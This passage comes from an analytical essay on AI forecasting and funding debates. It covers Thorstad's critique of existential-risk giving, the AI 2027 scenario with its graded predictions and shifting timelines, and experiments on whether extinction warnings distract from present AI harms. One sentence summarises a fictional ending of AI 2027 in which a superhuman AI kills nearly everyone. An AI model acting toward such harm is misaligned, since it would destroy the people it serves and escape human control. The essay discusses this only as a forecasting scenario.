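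The foundation's spending on global health has doubled, but global health's share of the total has fallen by twenty percentage points, so the claim is false in the first sense and true in the second. The third sense matters most to someone who might have received a malaria net, but the table doesn't show whether the claim is true in that sense. If the foundation would otherwise have spent all 250 million on health, AI safety has cost global health 50 million. If the 50 million came from a new donor who was afraid of AI and would not otherwise have given it to charity, AI safety has cost global health nothing.

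Musk had companies and money in technology, and there is little reason to think his $10 million would otherwise have gone to malaria. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of global health and had to choose among causes, so its $30 million grant to OpenAI is more likely to have come at the expense of another cause. At an illustrative $5,000 per life saved, a health charity could have saved 6,000 people with that money. But to count those lives as lost, we would have to know that the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on health that year. It also funded animal welfare and scientific research, and it could have kept the money for later.

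Two grants can't show whether giving as a whole shifted. To test Thorstad's claim, someone would have to add up every large donor's grants by cause and year, then estimate what each donor would have done otherwise, which is much harder. One could estimate this by comparing donors who became worried about AI with similar donors who didn't, and checking whether their giving to global health grew at different rates. Thorstad's claim is plausible for foundations that choose between the two causes, but he hasn't shown this for giving in general.

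His claim about the cause is also doubtful. He acknowledges that several recent arguments for existential risk don't rely on the singularity hypothesis. Chappell's argument from a 1% chance needs only a credible risk that superhuman AI will arrive soon. A donor persuaded by such an argument might have given the same amount without ever hearing of an intelligence explosion, so refuting the hypothesis would not necessarily lead her to move her donations back to global health.

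Thorstad does show that the expected date can matter enormously to someone who is deciding what to pay for. Some companies offer to preserve people's brains or bodies in the hope that a later technology will bring them back in digital form. He points out that the longer the wait, the more likely it is that the company will go out of business. Suppose it has a 1% chance of failing each year. Its chance of surviving from 2026 to 2045 is

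0.99¹⁹ ≈ 83%

but its chance of surviving to 3000 is

0.99⁹⁷⁴ ≈ 0.006%

A customer who expects the necessary technology in 2045 might reasonably pay for the service, but probably shouldn't if she is equally confident only that it will exist by 3000 and has no idea when.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, dates superhuman AI almost a thousand years earlier than 3000. Published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, it follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company's AI agents get better at programming, then take over AI research, and produce superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival and its AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. In the other, people slow down and keep control.

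The scenario is unusually specific. *Checking in on AI-2027* quotes its forecast that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025. It also describes a model trained with 10²⁷ calculations, fifty times as many as GPT-4, and new data centres that would allow ten times more. Readers can check such claims within months, unlike most claims about superhuman AI.

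Its authors' reputations helped *AI 2027* find an audience. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, now reads like a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. OpenAI hired him about a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024, in a dispute covered by the New York Times, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, the research organisation where Sarma and colleagues work.

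In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read *AI 2027*. Forecasters have used the scenario too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that a survey run by AI Digest helps to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI that automates AI research causes a surge in capabilities and a range of dangers. People were now measuring actual progress against a story that began as one possible future, much as van Lente would expect.

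*Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80% on the software test in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September, which it calls remarkably close to the forecast. But the forecast was only a few months old, and almost any sensible extension of the trend would have been close too. The match is therefore weak evidence for what the scenario predicts about 2027.

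In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published a fuller assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later suggested that the figure was more like 75%.

Part of the shortfall concerned how much AI was speeding up programmers. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial, published after the scenario, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The AI Futures Project says its estimate of the speedup in early 2025 was therefore too high, and that the actual speedup had reached about that level by late 2025. It suggests the grade is arguably too harsh, because starting from an overestimate makes later progress look slower than it was.

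That is a fair comment on the rate of improvement, but estimating when superhuman AI will arrive also requires the starting point. The scenario reaches superhuman AI about 33 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months and end around December 2028. The real delay could be longer, because the later part of the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development, and weaker acceleration early on would slow later progress too.

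The authors had said that the AI 2027 scenario was faster than their median forecast, so a slower pace doesn't by itself show that they were overconfident. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and they consider this a healthy response to evidence. In January 2026, he and two colleagues published a post on the AI Futures Project's blog to correct common misunderstandings about how their forecasts had changed. Because the scenario's title contains a year, many readers will have remembered that year rather than the median forecast.

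The scenario may also affect the outcome it describes. A government that finds it convincing might restrict AI companies and so delay superhuman AI. Another might speed up AI development because the scenario includes a race with China. If superhuman AI hasn't arrived by 2030, people will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or led governments to delay the technology. A forecast for 3000 avoids most of this difficulty, because nobody is likely to change a policy this year to prevent something in 2900.

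### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics have long complained that such scenarios take attention away from harms that are already happening. Thorstad begins his paper with a panel of AI researchers that regretted a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes. Their concern is close to Nordmann's worry about wasting ethical concern. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Bigang, low bar* quotes that editorial along with a Washington Post article in which critics said people worried about an AI apocalypse were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

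Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within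 ten years, or how large their impact would be.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. A dash means that the measure wasn't part of that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
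| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one of the six is. That figure, a fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, is the best evidence for distraction in the study. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The correction is necessary because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of those would pass an uncorrected test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. The fall did not reappear in the third study, which was larger.

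Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments are good evidence against the simple version of the complaint, that a few alarming headlines make readers forget about bias and job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of several years of alarming news, because each participant read five headlines and answered straight away. Warnings of extinction may also fail to distract people because the subject doesn't interest them much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking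 about death and misjudge exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and two of his three co-authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they had a practical use for the findings.

The complaint about money is separate, and public concern can't settle it. A survey participant can rate both extinction and bias at 9 out of 10, because the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. But if a research council with £10 million spends £6 million on existential risk, it has only £4 million left for everything else, even if every member is deeply worried about both extinction and bias.

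The participants were a representative sample of the public, but a few dozen donors, officials and company managers control much of the money for AI safety. These funders may have read hundreds of pages about superhuman AI, while the participants read five headlines. They could shift their budgets a great deal without any change in average public opinion. Public alarm about AI can also persuade a government to spend more on the whole subject, including bias and misinformation.

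An experiment could test this more directly by having participants read one of two sets of headlines, then divide a fixed sum between research on present harms and research on extinction. Ideally, the participants would be people who award grants for a living. If those who had read about extinction gave less to research on present harms than the others did, that would support the critics, even if they still rated bias as a serious concern.
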